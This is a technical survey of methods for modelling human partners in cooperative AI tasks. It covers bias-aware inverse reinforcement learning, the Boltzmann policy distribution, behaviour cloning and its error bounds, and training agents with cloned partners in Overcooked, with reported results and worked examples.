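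Biases about important objects are hard to detect. In a simple driving task on a grid, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the biases from 125 runs per driver. They recovered biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car cost 100 points and ended the run, so most drivers had a strong reason to notice parked cars whatever their bias.

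IRL was also tested on a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice and used two icy gaps between cones about equally often. IRL was given the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice between cones and adjust the noise and discount factor. The best fit was a noisier driver who mostly used the first gap and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A separate bonus for each gap might have fitted better, so the result doesn't rule out every reward. However, the simulated driver ignored the same objects throughout a run, so early choices helped predict later ones. A model that predicts each action from the current state alone cannot use that information.

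The method also recovered biases in a realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. It needed 80 runs per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The 215 drivers in this test were again simulated, and Banerjee and colleagues say that validating the method on human behaviour is an important next step.

### Looking only some way ahead

Standard IRL assumes that people take the entire future into account. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead assume that people look a limited number of steps ahead and that this number changes with the situation.

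Their version of adversarial IRL learns one reward and several policies. The policy with depth d adds up the reward over d steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. A small network called a router then decides how much weight each policy gets in each state:

π(h | s) = Σ_d p(d | s) · π_d(h | s)

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The possible depths were 2 to 10 steps for the crossing and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for the highway. They trained the models on some maps and traffic scenarios and tested them on others:

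| Method | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: log loss | Highway: accuracy | Highway: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.629 | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 2.11 | 0.654 | 2.68 |
| Weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 1.66 | 0.675 | 1.74 |
| Weights that depend on the state | 0.647 | 1.58 | 0.718 | 1.51 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.95 | 0.794 | 0.62 |

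Accuracy here is how often the person took the action the model rated most likely. State-dependent foresight raised accuracy from 0.549 to 0.647 on one task and from 0.629 to 0.718 on the other, but behaviour cloning was more accurate on both. On the highway task, a simple rule based on the time to collision was as accurate as behaviour cloning.

The log loss is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the person's action), so lower is better. Giving each of the five possible actions a probability of 20% produces a log loss of ln 5, or 1.61. The foresight model barely improves on this in the crossing task, with a log loss of 1.58, even though its top guess was right almost two-thirds of the time. It must have given very low probabilities to some of the actions people took. This is a serious weakness in a partner model, because an agent deciding whether to play safe needs to estimate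 how likely a mistake is. Cloning has an advantage on this measure because its training minimises the log loss directly.

The foresight model matched people's results over whole episodes slightly better than cloning did. On average, its success rate at crossing differed from a participant's by 0.178, compared with 0.190 for cloning. For overtaking every car on the highway, the gaps were 0.119 and 0.141. The model with the best next-step predictions therefore did not match people's outcomes best.

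It is less clear that the inferred depths measure how far ahead people look. On the crossing task, a single fixed depth provided more than half the gain in accuracy. Weights that vary by state also give the model extra freedom to fit behaviour that has nothing to do with foresight. As an independent check, Kim and colleagues compared the depths with questionnaires. People whose inferred depth varied more on the crossing task reported less anxiety (r = −0.295), but the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer significant after adjusting for task scores. On the highway, the inferred change in depth near another car was only weakly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model.

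A simpler way to make errors depend on the situation is to let β vary by state. Lerner (2024) proposes this in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* but had not run the planned experiments.

### Learning the whole planner

All of these models assume a particular type of error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, instead try to learn what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. Their neural network, whose structure resembles repeated calculation of Q, takes a map and a reward as input and returns a policy. Once the network has learned how the person plans, the program can infer an unknown reward by adjusting its estimate until the network's policy matches the person's.

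This only works with assumptions that limit the possible planners. Shah and colleagues first assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. The earlier explanation with both signs reversed would also satisfy this assumption, so they need a second one. They assume either that the designer knows the person's reward in some tasks and can use those tasks to train the planner, or that the person is close to optimal. In that second case, the program trains the network to imitate an optimal planner before adjusting the planner and the reward together.

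The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators on random grids. Six of them acted without noise: an optimal one, two that overvalued immediate rewards, a short-sighted one, and two that over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would succeed. The other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. Averaged over the 12 demonstrators, the results were:

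| Method | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 59% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 79.7% | 59% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
| Planner and reward learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 61% |
| Planner and reward learned together, no such start | 2.6% | 69% |
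| Exact planner with a fixed choice rule | 71.9% | 24% |

Learning the planner led to better rewards than assuming the wrong one. Without the near-optimal start, however, the method made the best predictions for every demonstrator but learned an almost useless reward. This version is therefore a good partner model for an agent that already has the task's reward, but not for one that needs to learn the goal. The exact planner's predictions were hardly better than random guessing among five actions, though Shah and colleagues point out that high accuracy is difficult because a state often has several optimal actions.

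Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with the loss from using an approximate network. With the optimal demonstrator, the reward inferred using the exact planner led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. The exact planner also did better with the five biased demonstrators that acted without noise. But it did worse with five of the six noisy demonstrators, and reached only 8.7% with two of them. The conclusion therefore holds for people who are consistently biased, but not for people who are also noisy in a way the exact planner doesn't allow for. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, far more than an agent could collect from one partner.

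### Giving probabilities to whole policies

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of trajectories. The resulting Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) is

p(π) ∝ p₀(π) · exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and p₀ describes how common each policy would be if rewards didn't matter. The model assumes that a person has one policy and keeps to it. Each observed action therefore makes some policies more probable and others less, and the prediction is an average over all of them:

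P(next action h | past actions) = Σ_π π(h | s) · P(π | past actions)

With a continuous range of policies, the sum becomes an integral.

For the commuter who takes route A four days running, suppose there are only three policies, each of which uses its favourite route 90% of the time and the other two 5% each. With the earlier rewards of −2 for A, −1 for B and −3 for C, the average reward per trip is −2.00 for the policy that favours A, −1.15 for B and −2.85 for C. If J is the average reward per trip, β is 1 and p₀ is equal for all three, the probability of the policy that favours A is initially

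e^−2.00 / (e^−2.00 + e^−1.15 + e^−2.85) = 27%

A trip by A is 18 times more likely under this policy than under either of the others, so the probabilities change quickly:

| Trips so far, all by A | Probability of the policy that favours A | Predicted probability of A next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 28% |
| 1 | 87% | 79% |
| 2 | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 90% |

The ordinary Boltzmann model stayed at 24.5% throughout. The BPD adapts more slowly if J includes all future trips, as in the full definition. With γ = 0.9, the differences in J are ten times as large, and the policy that favours A becomes the most probable only after three trips.

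If A then closes and route D opens, the earlier trips by A carry no information about the new choice in this small example, so the model uses only the lengths of the routes and gives D a probability of 21%. This is a good prediction if the commuter took A out of habit, but not if they took it because they love the park that A and D both go through. The BPD cannot infer that the commuter loves parks because its reward is fixed in advance.

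The BPD is also closely related to the cloned policy that started each count at one. If β is 0 and p₀ treats every mixture of the three routes as equally likely, both models give A a probability of 71% on day five. The reward provides the BPD's initial expectations, and the person's actions gradually override them.

A kitchen has far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan represent them with a neural network f(s, z). Its inputs are the state and a list z of 1,000 random numbers, and its output is a probability for each action. Each value of z corresponds to one policy. To train the network, the program repeats the following steps:

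1. Draw several values of z and let the resulting policies play the game.
2. Train a discriminator to give high scores d(π) to the network's policies and low scores to policies drawn from p₀.
3. Adjust the network to increase the average of β · J(π) − d(π).

The first term rewards policies that play well, and the second keeps them varied, because the discriminator easily recognises policies that are all alike. This requires no human data. To predict a person's actions, the program draws 50,000 policies, records one episode with each, and trains a sequence model to predict the next action from everything earlier in the episode. The sequence model thus learns to identify which sort of player is acting.

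In a simulated orchard, people walked round an obstacle to pick an apple and then walked back. When z contained only two numbers, one came to control the direction on the way out and the other the direction on the way back. The BPD predicted people who usually took the same direction particularly well. It also predicted those who chose a direction at random each time better than the Boltzmann model did, because they never turned back halfway, whereas the Boltzmann model allows for turning back at every step.

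In recordings of people playing *Overcooked* in three kitchens, the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) predicted the next action almost as well as behaviour cloning did. The cloned policy had learned from recordings of other people in the same kitchen, while the BPD adapted to each player within an episode of about three minutes. Since the BPD and the ordinary Boltzmann model used the same reward, this is strong evidence that much of the ordinary model's error came from ignoring the consistency of a person's behaviour over time.

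This result needs qualifying because most of the recorded actions were "stay". A version of the BPD without any reward seemed to rival cloning, largely because it predicted "stay" so often. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out these actions, that version did poorly, so including the reward did help. The ordinary Boltzmann model, which had been no better than random guessing when all actions were counted, improved but remained behind cloning and the BPD. With "stay" left out, the BPD's top prediction was right slightly less often than the cloned policy's.

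Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents to cooperate with each model and paired them with a proxy human, a cloned policy fitted to separate recordings. In all three kitchens, agents trained with the BPD earned more reward than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Their rewards were close to those of agents trained with a cloned partner, but not always higher. Letting an agent remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference, although this should help it adapt. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect such agents are hard to train.

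### What the designer still has to supply

Each of these models replaces the assumption of noisy maximisation with other assumptions, and each leaves some people out:

| Model | What it needs in advance | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Rewards of the training tasks and the real transitions | People whose beliefs change, or who plan badly despite correct beliefs |
| Limited attention | The reward and the types of bias to look for | People whose attention shifts during an episode |
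| State-dependent foresight | A list of possible depths | People whose errors come from habit or false beliefs |
| Learned planner | Some known rewards, or a person who is close to optimal | People who plan differently in different tasks |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | The reward, a simulator of the task and a value for β | People who are far from optimal or who change their policy |

Knowing the reward is a mild requirement in the kitchen if the player is mainly trying to deliver soups. For an agent that has to infer the team's goal, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* suggests using the BPD as the choice rule in IRL, but leaves this to future work.

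For a partner model, the most important omission is that people adapt to the agent. In the earlier example, the player takes a corridor on four of the first five trips, keeps meeting the agent there and avoids it on the next five. Suppose the BPD allows for two policies that start out equally probable, one that takes the corridor 90% of the time and one that goes round 90% of the time. After five trips, the first policy is 9³ = 729 times as probable as the second. Each trip round divides this ratio by 9, so the model wrongly predicts the corridor on trips six, seven and eight, assigns both routes equal probability on trip nine, and predicts correctly only on trip ten. An agent that understood why the player was avoiding the corridor could have predicted the change from the collisions.

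## How behaviour cloning copies a partner

Reward-based models need a theory of how people go wrong, whether through false beliefs, a short planning horizon or habit. Behaviour cloning instead learns from recordings of what people do, so the quality of the partner model depends on whom the modeller recorded, which inputs the model receives and where the agent uses it.

### From joint games to a fitted policy

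To build the clone for *Overcooked*, Carroll and colleagues recruited people online to play in pairs in five kitchens:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Games kept | Minimum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players easily collide | 16 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs | 17 | 280 |
| Coordination Ring | The players have to get past each other on a ring | 16 | 150 |
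| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone | 12 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round | 15 | 180 |

Carroll and colleagues discarded games that ended before the full length of about 1,200 time steps or earned less than a minimum, roughly what one person could earn alone. Nobody can earn anything alone in Forced Coordination, so the minimum there must have had another basis. This filtering removed pairs in which somebody had stopped trying, but also pairs who tried and played badly. The clone therefore copies fairly competent players, and an agent that relies on it will be least prepared for the weakest ones.

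They then took the following steps for each kitchen:

1. Divide the games at random into two groups, one for the clone and one for the proxy human that takes a person's place in tests.
2. Split each game into two single-player sequences, so that the other player becomes part of the state.
3. Convert each state into a list of 64 features.
4. Fit a neural network to 85% of the group's data.
5. Check its predictions on the remaining 15%.

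Each kitchen yields about 18,000 steps of joint play, or 36,000 state-action pairs. Half of these are reserved for the proxy human, and the clone learns from about 15,300 pairs.

The fit minimises the cross-entropy, which is the same log loss that Kim and colleagues used. It is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the person's action). A network that gives all six actions the same probability has a loss of ln 6, or 1.79. If players in some situation pick up a dish 9 times out of 10, the loss there is lowest when the network gives the dish a probability of 90%, whether or not the dish is the better choice. Cloning can therefore copy a player who always goes for the dish when an onion would be worth more, whereas the Boltzmann rule could give that choice a probability of at most one half.

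Carroll and colleagues designed the features by hand because they had so little data. For each player, the features give the relative positions of the other player and the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispensers and serving counter. They also give the location of the nearest pot in each of five conditions, from empty to ready, along with the player's own position, the direction they face and any empty counters beside them. The network has two layers of 64 units and about 8,700 parameters.

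They trained each model five times from different random starting points, then picked one clone and one proxy human by hand. They wanted the proxy to score slightly higher than the clone because they expected a clone to play a little worse than the person it copies. The choice therefore depended on how well the models played, not on how accurately they predicted people.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for example when two of them kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues therefore made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. As far as they could tell, this had little effect other than freeing stuck clones. But people also stand still on purpose, for instance during the 20 steps a soup takes to cook, and the rule as they describe it would interrupt this waiting too.

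In early tests, these clones did better than models trained with GAIL. When Carroll and colleagues paired each clone with a copy of itself, most played about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Carroll and colleagues used only imitation because people may not be playing an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observational self-play, adds self-play to imitation, which reduces the data needed if people are playing one. But if both players habitually fetch a dish for the same soup, neither is responding well to the other, and self-play would push the model away from that habit.

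### What cloning still assumes

A clone needs recordings of situations like those the agent will use it in. If a situation arises once every 5,000 steps, the training data contain about three examples of it. If a player fumbled in one of them, the clone may learn that people fumble there a third of the time. The network also learns from similar situations, but this helps only if people behave similarly in them.

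The inputs must also include whatever the person reacts to. The 64 features show whether a soup is cooking but not for how long. Suppose players stand by the pot for 15 steps and always leave to fetch a dish on the 16th. The features are the same at all 16 steps, so the clone learns to leave with a probability of 1/16 at every step. Without the rule for stuck players, it would leave on the 16th step on average, as people do, but 28% of the time it would leave within the first 5 steps, and another 28% of the time it would still be there after 20.

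Finally, the person's policy must be stable, since a fixed clone can't follow what a player learns during a game. Carroll and colleagues suggest recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, or an explicit model of how people learn. A recurrent network would have to learn how players change from at most 17 games per kitchen. In those games people adapt to other people, and they may adapt differently to the agent.

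### One policy for many people

The recordings come from many people, but the clone is a single policy. With enough data and a flexible network, the fit approaches

π(h | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · πᵢ(h | s)

where πᵢ is the policy of person i and wᵢ(s) is that person's share of all recorded visits to state s.

Suppose half of the players in Counter Circuit always pass onions over the counter and the other half always carry them round. The clone passes the onion with 50% probability on each trip, so the probability that it uses the same method on four trips in a row is only 1/8. Otherwise it mixes the two methods, which no recorded player does. Its average log loss per choice can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, however many games the modeller records.

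This can affect whether an agent waits at the counter. Suppose waiting is worth 3 if the partner passes the onion and −1 otherwise, while another job is worth 1.5 either way. Under the clone's predictions, waiting is worth 1 on average, so the agent always does the other job. An agent that knew its partner's type would wait only for the first type, and would earn 2.25 on average.

The shares also vary from state to state, because good players produce most of the recordings in which a soup is ready and poor players produce most of those in which something has gone wrong. So the clone may play like an expert in one state and like a beginner in the next. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning several models from different people and letting the agent choose the most likely one during play, much as Nikolaidis and colleagues did with their two types of worker.

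### How errors compound

When an agent uses the clone to predict a real person's next action, a mistake does not affect the next prediction, because the person's actual move determines the next state. But an agent that trains with the clone, or plans many steps ahead, uses the clone's actions to generate later states. This can cause a form of distribution shift, in which a wrong action leads to a state that people seldom reach, where the clone has little data and is more likely to make another mistake.

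Ross and Bagnell gave the classic analysis in 2010. Suppose a clone chooses differently from the person with probability ε in the states that the person visits, and a step can cost at most 1. Over T steps, the clone's expected cost then exceeds the person's by at most

ε · T²

With an error rate of 0.01 and a game of 400 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 400² = 1,600. This is uninformative, because the loss summed over 400 steps can't exceed 400. The bound falls below 400 only if the error rate is below 0.0025.

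The damage from an error rate of 0.01 depends on how quickly the clone recovers. If the first mistake ruins the rest of the game, the clone spends about 303 of the 400 steps off course on average. This falls to about 36 steps if the clone takes 10 steps on average to recover, and to 4 if it recovers at once. Two clones that keep walking into each other are close to the worst case, so the random action after three steps can help a lot, even though it makes the clone less like a person at that moment.

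### Asking what the person would do

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed the problem in 2011 with dataset aggregation (DAgger), which collects data in the states that the clone itself reaches:

1. Fit a clone to the demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the person what they would do in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the data, fit the clone again and repeat.

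If the final clone errs with probability ε in the states it visits itself, its expected extra cost is at most about u · ε · T, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the person takes over afterwards. With the same numbers as before, this bound is 4u. If the person could recover from any wrong action at an extra cost of 5, the bound would be 20. If even the person could not rescue the game, u could be as high as 400, and the bound would again be 1,600.

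DAgger is better for copying a teacher who knows the right action than for modelling a partner. Most recorded actions in *Overcooked* are "stay", but a player who is shown a paused screen and has time to think might seldom give that answer. The new data would then describe a more decisive player than the one the agent will meet. Carroll and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a variant that avoids this problem. People regularly play with the current agent, and the modeller refits the clone to those games. This records what people do at normal speed, including in situations that only the agent brings about, but it requires new volunteers in every round.

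### When longer games need no extra demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. For a clone fitted by minimising the log loss, the number of demonstrations required does not depend on episode length if the total reward in an episode stays within a fixed range and the set of policies the clone can represent does not become more complex as episodes get longer. A network that applies the same rule at every step can meet the second condition, but one with separate parameters for each step does not. The result also assumes that the clone can represent the demonstrator's policy.

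The simplest case shows why the clone's loss, as a share of the reward range, need not grow with the length of the game. Suppose the person always acts the same way in the same state, and the modeller picks as the clone any one of 1,000 candidate policies that matches the person's actions throughout 100 recorded games. A candidate that would depart from the person's actions somewhere in a fraction p of games has a probability of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ of passing this test. For p = 10%, that is about 0.00003, so the chance that any of the 1,000 candidates departs this often and still passes is below 3%. The calculation counts whole games, so it is the same whether a game has 40 steps or 4,000. The clone can lose at most the full range of a game's total reward in each game where it departs, so if it departs in fewer than 10% of games, its average loss is below 10% of that range.

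A clone with an error rate of 0.01 per step still makes at least one mistake in 98% of games of 400 steps. The result means that longer games need not require more demonstrations to make such mistakes rare. If the person acts partly at random, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. For people who don't act at random, Foster, Block and Misra also showed that methods such as DAgger cannot in general improve on cloning without further assumptions about the policies.

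In *Overcooked*, longer games allow more soups, so the range of the total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps. The guarantee therefore worsens linearly with the length of the game, which is still far better than quadratically. The assumption about the demonstrator's policy is a bigger problem, because the clone can't represent a person who remembers earlier trips or adapts to the agent, or a group in which some people always pass onions and others always carry them.

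### Starting from optimal play

A network that starts with random weights has to learn the whole task from human data, including how to make a soup. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) propose starting with a network that already plays almost optimally. They train it by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, then continue training it on human demonstrations. In Bayesian terms, this replaces a prior belief that people act at random with a prior belief that they play well. Yang and colleagues assume only that human play is closer to optimal than to random.

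Yang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person, training the models on 40 games in 40 different kitchens and testing them in five new ones. The models received the full state as 910 numbers, because features designed by hand for one kitchen may not suit another. In one version, the researchers froze every layer of the pretrained network except the last, so the human data could change only how the model combined features it had learned from optimal play.

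| Model | Log loss in training | Log loss in new kitchens | Delivers soups with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 1.34 | 1.60 | No |
| Pretrained | 1.09 | 1.70 | Yes |
| Pretrained and frozen | 1.23 | 1.61 | Yes |

The plain clone earned no reward in any of the five test kitchens, but its log loss was slightly lower than the other models'. Yang and colleagues traced this to the plain clone giving too high a probability to the action "stay", which is an easy way to lower the loss when people stay put about half the time. A model that ignored the kitchen and always gave "stay" 50% and the other five actions 10% each would have a log loss of about 1.50 for a person who stays half the time. That is lower than the loss of any of the three models, so log loss was a poor guide to whether a model had learned to play.

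Pretraining did not replace data from the test kitchen. A plain clone trained on that kitchen, with half as many recorded steps, had a log loss of 1.10 there, and pretraining did not improve on this (1.12).

The simulated person in the main experiments also suited the method well. At each step, it stayed put with probability one half and otherwise followed an efficient plan for its next task. A model that starts from optimal play has little to learn about such a person except the pauses. Yang and colleagues report similar results from preliminary tests with two other simulated people, who also made noisy choices, but they did not test the method on real players.

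Where recordings of real players lack data, the pretrained model would probably predict nearly optimal play, so the method again assumes by default that the person maximises a reward. This default is sensible for a person who is merely slow, but for the player who fetches dishes out of habit, it brings back the error of predicting that they will turn round for an onion.

### Writing the behaviour as a program

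Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, restrict the policy differently. They assume that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Their method, ROTE, represents each script as a short computer program and needs no reward. Because a program can have a memory, it can easily represent the cook who strictly alternates between two pots, unlike a policy based only on the current state.

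ROTE shows a language model about 20 steps of a person's behaviour and has it write 30 Python programs that might explain it. Each program predicts one action per step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, divides ε equally among the other actions, and uses Bayes' theorem to weight the programs by how well they fit the behaviour. It also replaces programs that fit very badly. It then predicts the person's actions by a weighted vote among the programs.

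The weights quickly favour the program that predicts best. With six actions and ε = 0.1, each program gives the action it predicts a probability of 0.9 and each of the other five a probability of 0.02. If one program is right on 19 of 20 steps and another on 15, the observed actions are 45⁴, or about 4 million, times more likely under the first. The prior, which comes from the probability that the language model assigns to each program's text, would have to favour the second program by more than that factor to reverse this.

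Jha and colleagues had 10 people act out 10 scripts in a grid world, such as patrolling the edge or moving blocks of one colour into a corner. When ROTE predicted several steps ahead, it was right about 33% of the time. A language model that predicted the actions directly reached 18% at best, hardly more than the 17% expected from guessing. ROTE was also significantly more accurate than a cloned policy, and about as accurate as 25 other people who tried to predict the same players. These people did better than ROTE when the player was pursuing a goal, but worse when the movements were repetitive.

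In another test, with scripted agents, ROTE reused programs from one grid in a different one without changing their weights, and again predicted more accurately than the alternatives, including cloning. A short program such as "move right until you reach a wall, then turn" still applies on a new map, whereas a network may have learned details of the old one.

The comparison between ROTE and cloning has weaknesses. The clone was trained on images of scripted agents, while ROTE received the objects' coordinates and could draw on what its language model had learned about programming. The people were also asked to follow scripts, which suits a method that looks for scripts, and they had no partner to react to. The results support ROTE for routines that a few lines of code can describe, but it has not been tested on people who adjust to a partner in a shared kitchen.

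### Telling the clone which style to copy

The problem of players who pass onions and players who carry them calls for a model that can keep the two styles apart. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, add a variable m, which stands for what the person might be saying to themselves, such as "I'll pass this over the counter". The policy then becomes

p(h | s) = ∫ p(h | s, m) · p(m | s) dm

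Two people in the same state can act differently because their m differs. If the clone also keeps the same m for several trips, it will either pass every onion or carry every onion, as real players do.

Nobody recorded what the demonstrators were thinking, so MIMIC uses a vision-language model to invent their thoughts. The model takes eight recordings at a time and writes a line of thought for each that distinguishes it from the others. A second program turns each line into a list of numbers. MIMIC then trains a policy that takes both the state and these numbers as input, and a generator that produces new numbers from recent images. During play, the generator updates the numbers at regular intervals. A designer can also start an episode with a written description of the style they want.

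Trivedi and colleagues compared MIMIC with a clone that used the same kind of network but no inner speech. They paired each with a proxy human for 100 games of *Overcooked*. In Cramped Room, the average reward was 115.8 with the clone and 151.8 with MIMIC, a difference of nearly two soups. The difference was about the same when the models received images instead of features (73.6 with the clone and 108.8 with MIMIC), but it was smaller in Asymmetric Advantages (215.8 and 227.6).

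It is less clear that the words themselves produced the improvement. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced the inner speech with random numbers on a task in which a robot aligns boxes, the robot did worse than with MIMIC but still better than the plain clone. Part of the gain on that task may therefore have come from giving the policy an extra input that varies. To test the steering, they asked a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well the robot's behaviour matched a given description. The average ratings were around 4, including for descriptions of recordings outside the training data, but they are hard to interpret without ratings for deliberately mismatched descriptions.

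A designer could use MIMIC to produce practice partners with different styles, including styles that are rare in the recordings. Predicting a particular person is harder, because the model must infer that person's m from a few seconds of play. The rewards in *Overcooked* don't show whether it can do this, since a model can deliver more soups with a proxy human by playing better than the people it is supposed to copy.

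## Training an agent to work with a cloned partner

A clone predicts what a person will do next. To work with that person, an agent also needs its own policy, ideally the best response to the clone. Carroll and colleagues look for this policy by training the agent with the clone as the second cook.

### The clone as part of the kitchen

At each time step, the program draws an action from the clone's probabilities, combines it with the agent's action and advances the game. The clone never changes, so the agent has an ordinary one-player problem. Carroll and colleagues solve it with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The program doesn't need to calculate the sum over the person's actions in the transition formula, because drawing the clone's actions many times has the same effect.

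The agent earns the 20 points for a soup only after a long chain of correct actions, so early in training it also gets small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking and putting a soup in a dish. These extra rewards shrink to zero as training goes on.

Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook and left the clone to score alone. A beginner mostly gets in the clone's way, so standing aside may have been the first improvement such an agent found. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by starting with self-play and shifting gradually to the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent trains only with itself for the first 500,000 steps. The share of self-play then falls linearly to zero at 3 million steps. The gradual shift isn't needed in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score without the other.

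The resulting agent is trained to respond to a person, so it does not play like one. If its partner always goes for the dish, the best response is to fill the pot, whereas an imitator would fetch a dish too. The imitator learns its own policy from the recordings, while the clone-trained agent uses the same recordings only to predict its partner.

Reinforcement learning against a clone also tends to exploit the clone's errors, a risk that imitation lacks. Suppose 20 plans would each score 100 points with real people, but the clone's errors shift each plan's apparent score at random, with a standard deviation of 10. The plan that looks best will appear to score about 119 on average, but it will still score 100 with real people. If the plans differ in value, the agent may also pick a worse one.

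### Scores with a proxy human

Carroll and colleagues compared six agents in their simulated kitchens:

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Partner it is prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Reinforcement learning with copies of itself | A copy of itself |
| Population-based training | Reinforcement learning in a group of three, where altered copies of the best replace the worst | The other group members |
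| Coupled planner | Searches for the best joint plan, and again after each step | A near-optimal player |
| Clone-trained agent | Reinforcement learning with the clone | The clone |
| Planner with a clone | Searches for the best plan given the clone's most likely actions | The clone |
| Imitator | Acts as the clone would | None in particular |

Each agent played with the proxy human, the second cloned policy, which Carroll and colleagues had fitted to separate recordings. Each game lasted 400 steps, and the learning agents' scores are averages over 100 games for each of five training runs. Carroll and colleagues also trained a reference agent with the proxy human itself. The reference agent's score shows how well an agent could do with this partner if its model of the partner were exact.

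In all five kitchens, the self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves but much worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even the imitator. The reference agent scored far higher with the same proxy, so the proxy's weaknesses do not explain the two agents' poor results. The clone-trained agent did better than either of them and came closer to the reference agent.

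This test favours the clone-trained agent, because the clone and the proxy human learned from the same pool of players by the same method. Carroll and colleagues say the clone is probably more like the proxy than like a real person. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), Liang, Chen and colleagues warned that agents trained with a clone can easily exploit a proxy human in ways that do not carry over to real players, and they relied on games with people to judge such agents.

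### A planner stuck in a loop

The planners were fast enough for only two of the kitchens. The coupled planner was excellent with a copy of itself, but its score dropped sharply with the proxy human. Much of the drop seemed to come from the planner's assumption that its partner would move optimally, when the proxy moved much more slowly. The planner did well when it used the proxy's exact policy as its partner model, but it could do much worse with the clone as its model, because both players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

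The loops arose because Carroll and colleagues had made every player in this test deterministic to keep the search manageable. Suppose the clone predicts that a partner blocking the pot will step aside, but the proxy's most likely action there is to wait. The planner waits for the proxy to move, the proxy waits too, and since nothing in the kitchen changes, both keep waiting. If the proxy instead moved with 10% probability at each step, the wait would last 10 steps on average.

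A small error in a partner model can therefore ruin almost the whole game if the agent treats the model's prediction as certain. The agent trained with a clone had practice with a partner that did not always take the most likely action, because the clone acted partly at random.

### Sixty people in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test the agents with real players. Each person played all five kitchens with either the self-play, the population-trained or the clone-trained agent. The clone-trained agent earned more reward than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, the type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the clone-trained agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

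These figures exclude 41 games, which Carroll and colleagues removed because the recording was broken or because the person was not trying to cooperate and, for instance, got in the agent's way on purpose. The result is weaker with the uncooperative games included. The effect of agent type shrank to F(2,250) = 4.10, and the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). They again report p < .01 for the overall effect, but F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to a p of about .018.

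A conference reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper noted that the error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens. Another asked whether people had improved as they moved through the kitchens, which came in a fixed order. Such improvement would affect all three agents alike, so it would not undermine the comparison between them, but it would make differences between kitchens hard to interpret.

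Carroll and colleagues suspect that results varied between kitchens mainly because the quality of the clone and of the training varied. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of people, the agent's advantage disappeared. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, training had gone badly and the agent left most of the work to its partner. In some cases, though, people earned significantly more with the clone-trained agent than with each other. An imitator seldom does better than the people it copies, so it would probably have earned less than the clone-trained agent in those cases, but the study did not include one.

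Carroll and colleagues also found that the clone predicted people's moves in these games much better than self-play agents used as partner models. The self-play agents often assigned high probability to the wrong moves. To keep the log loss finite, the calculation raised any probability below 0.001 to 0.001, which reduced the self-play agents' loss more than the clone's.

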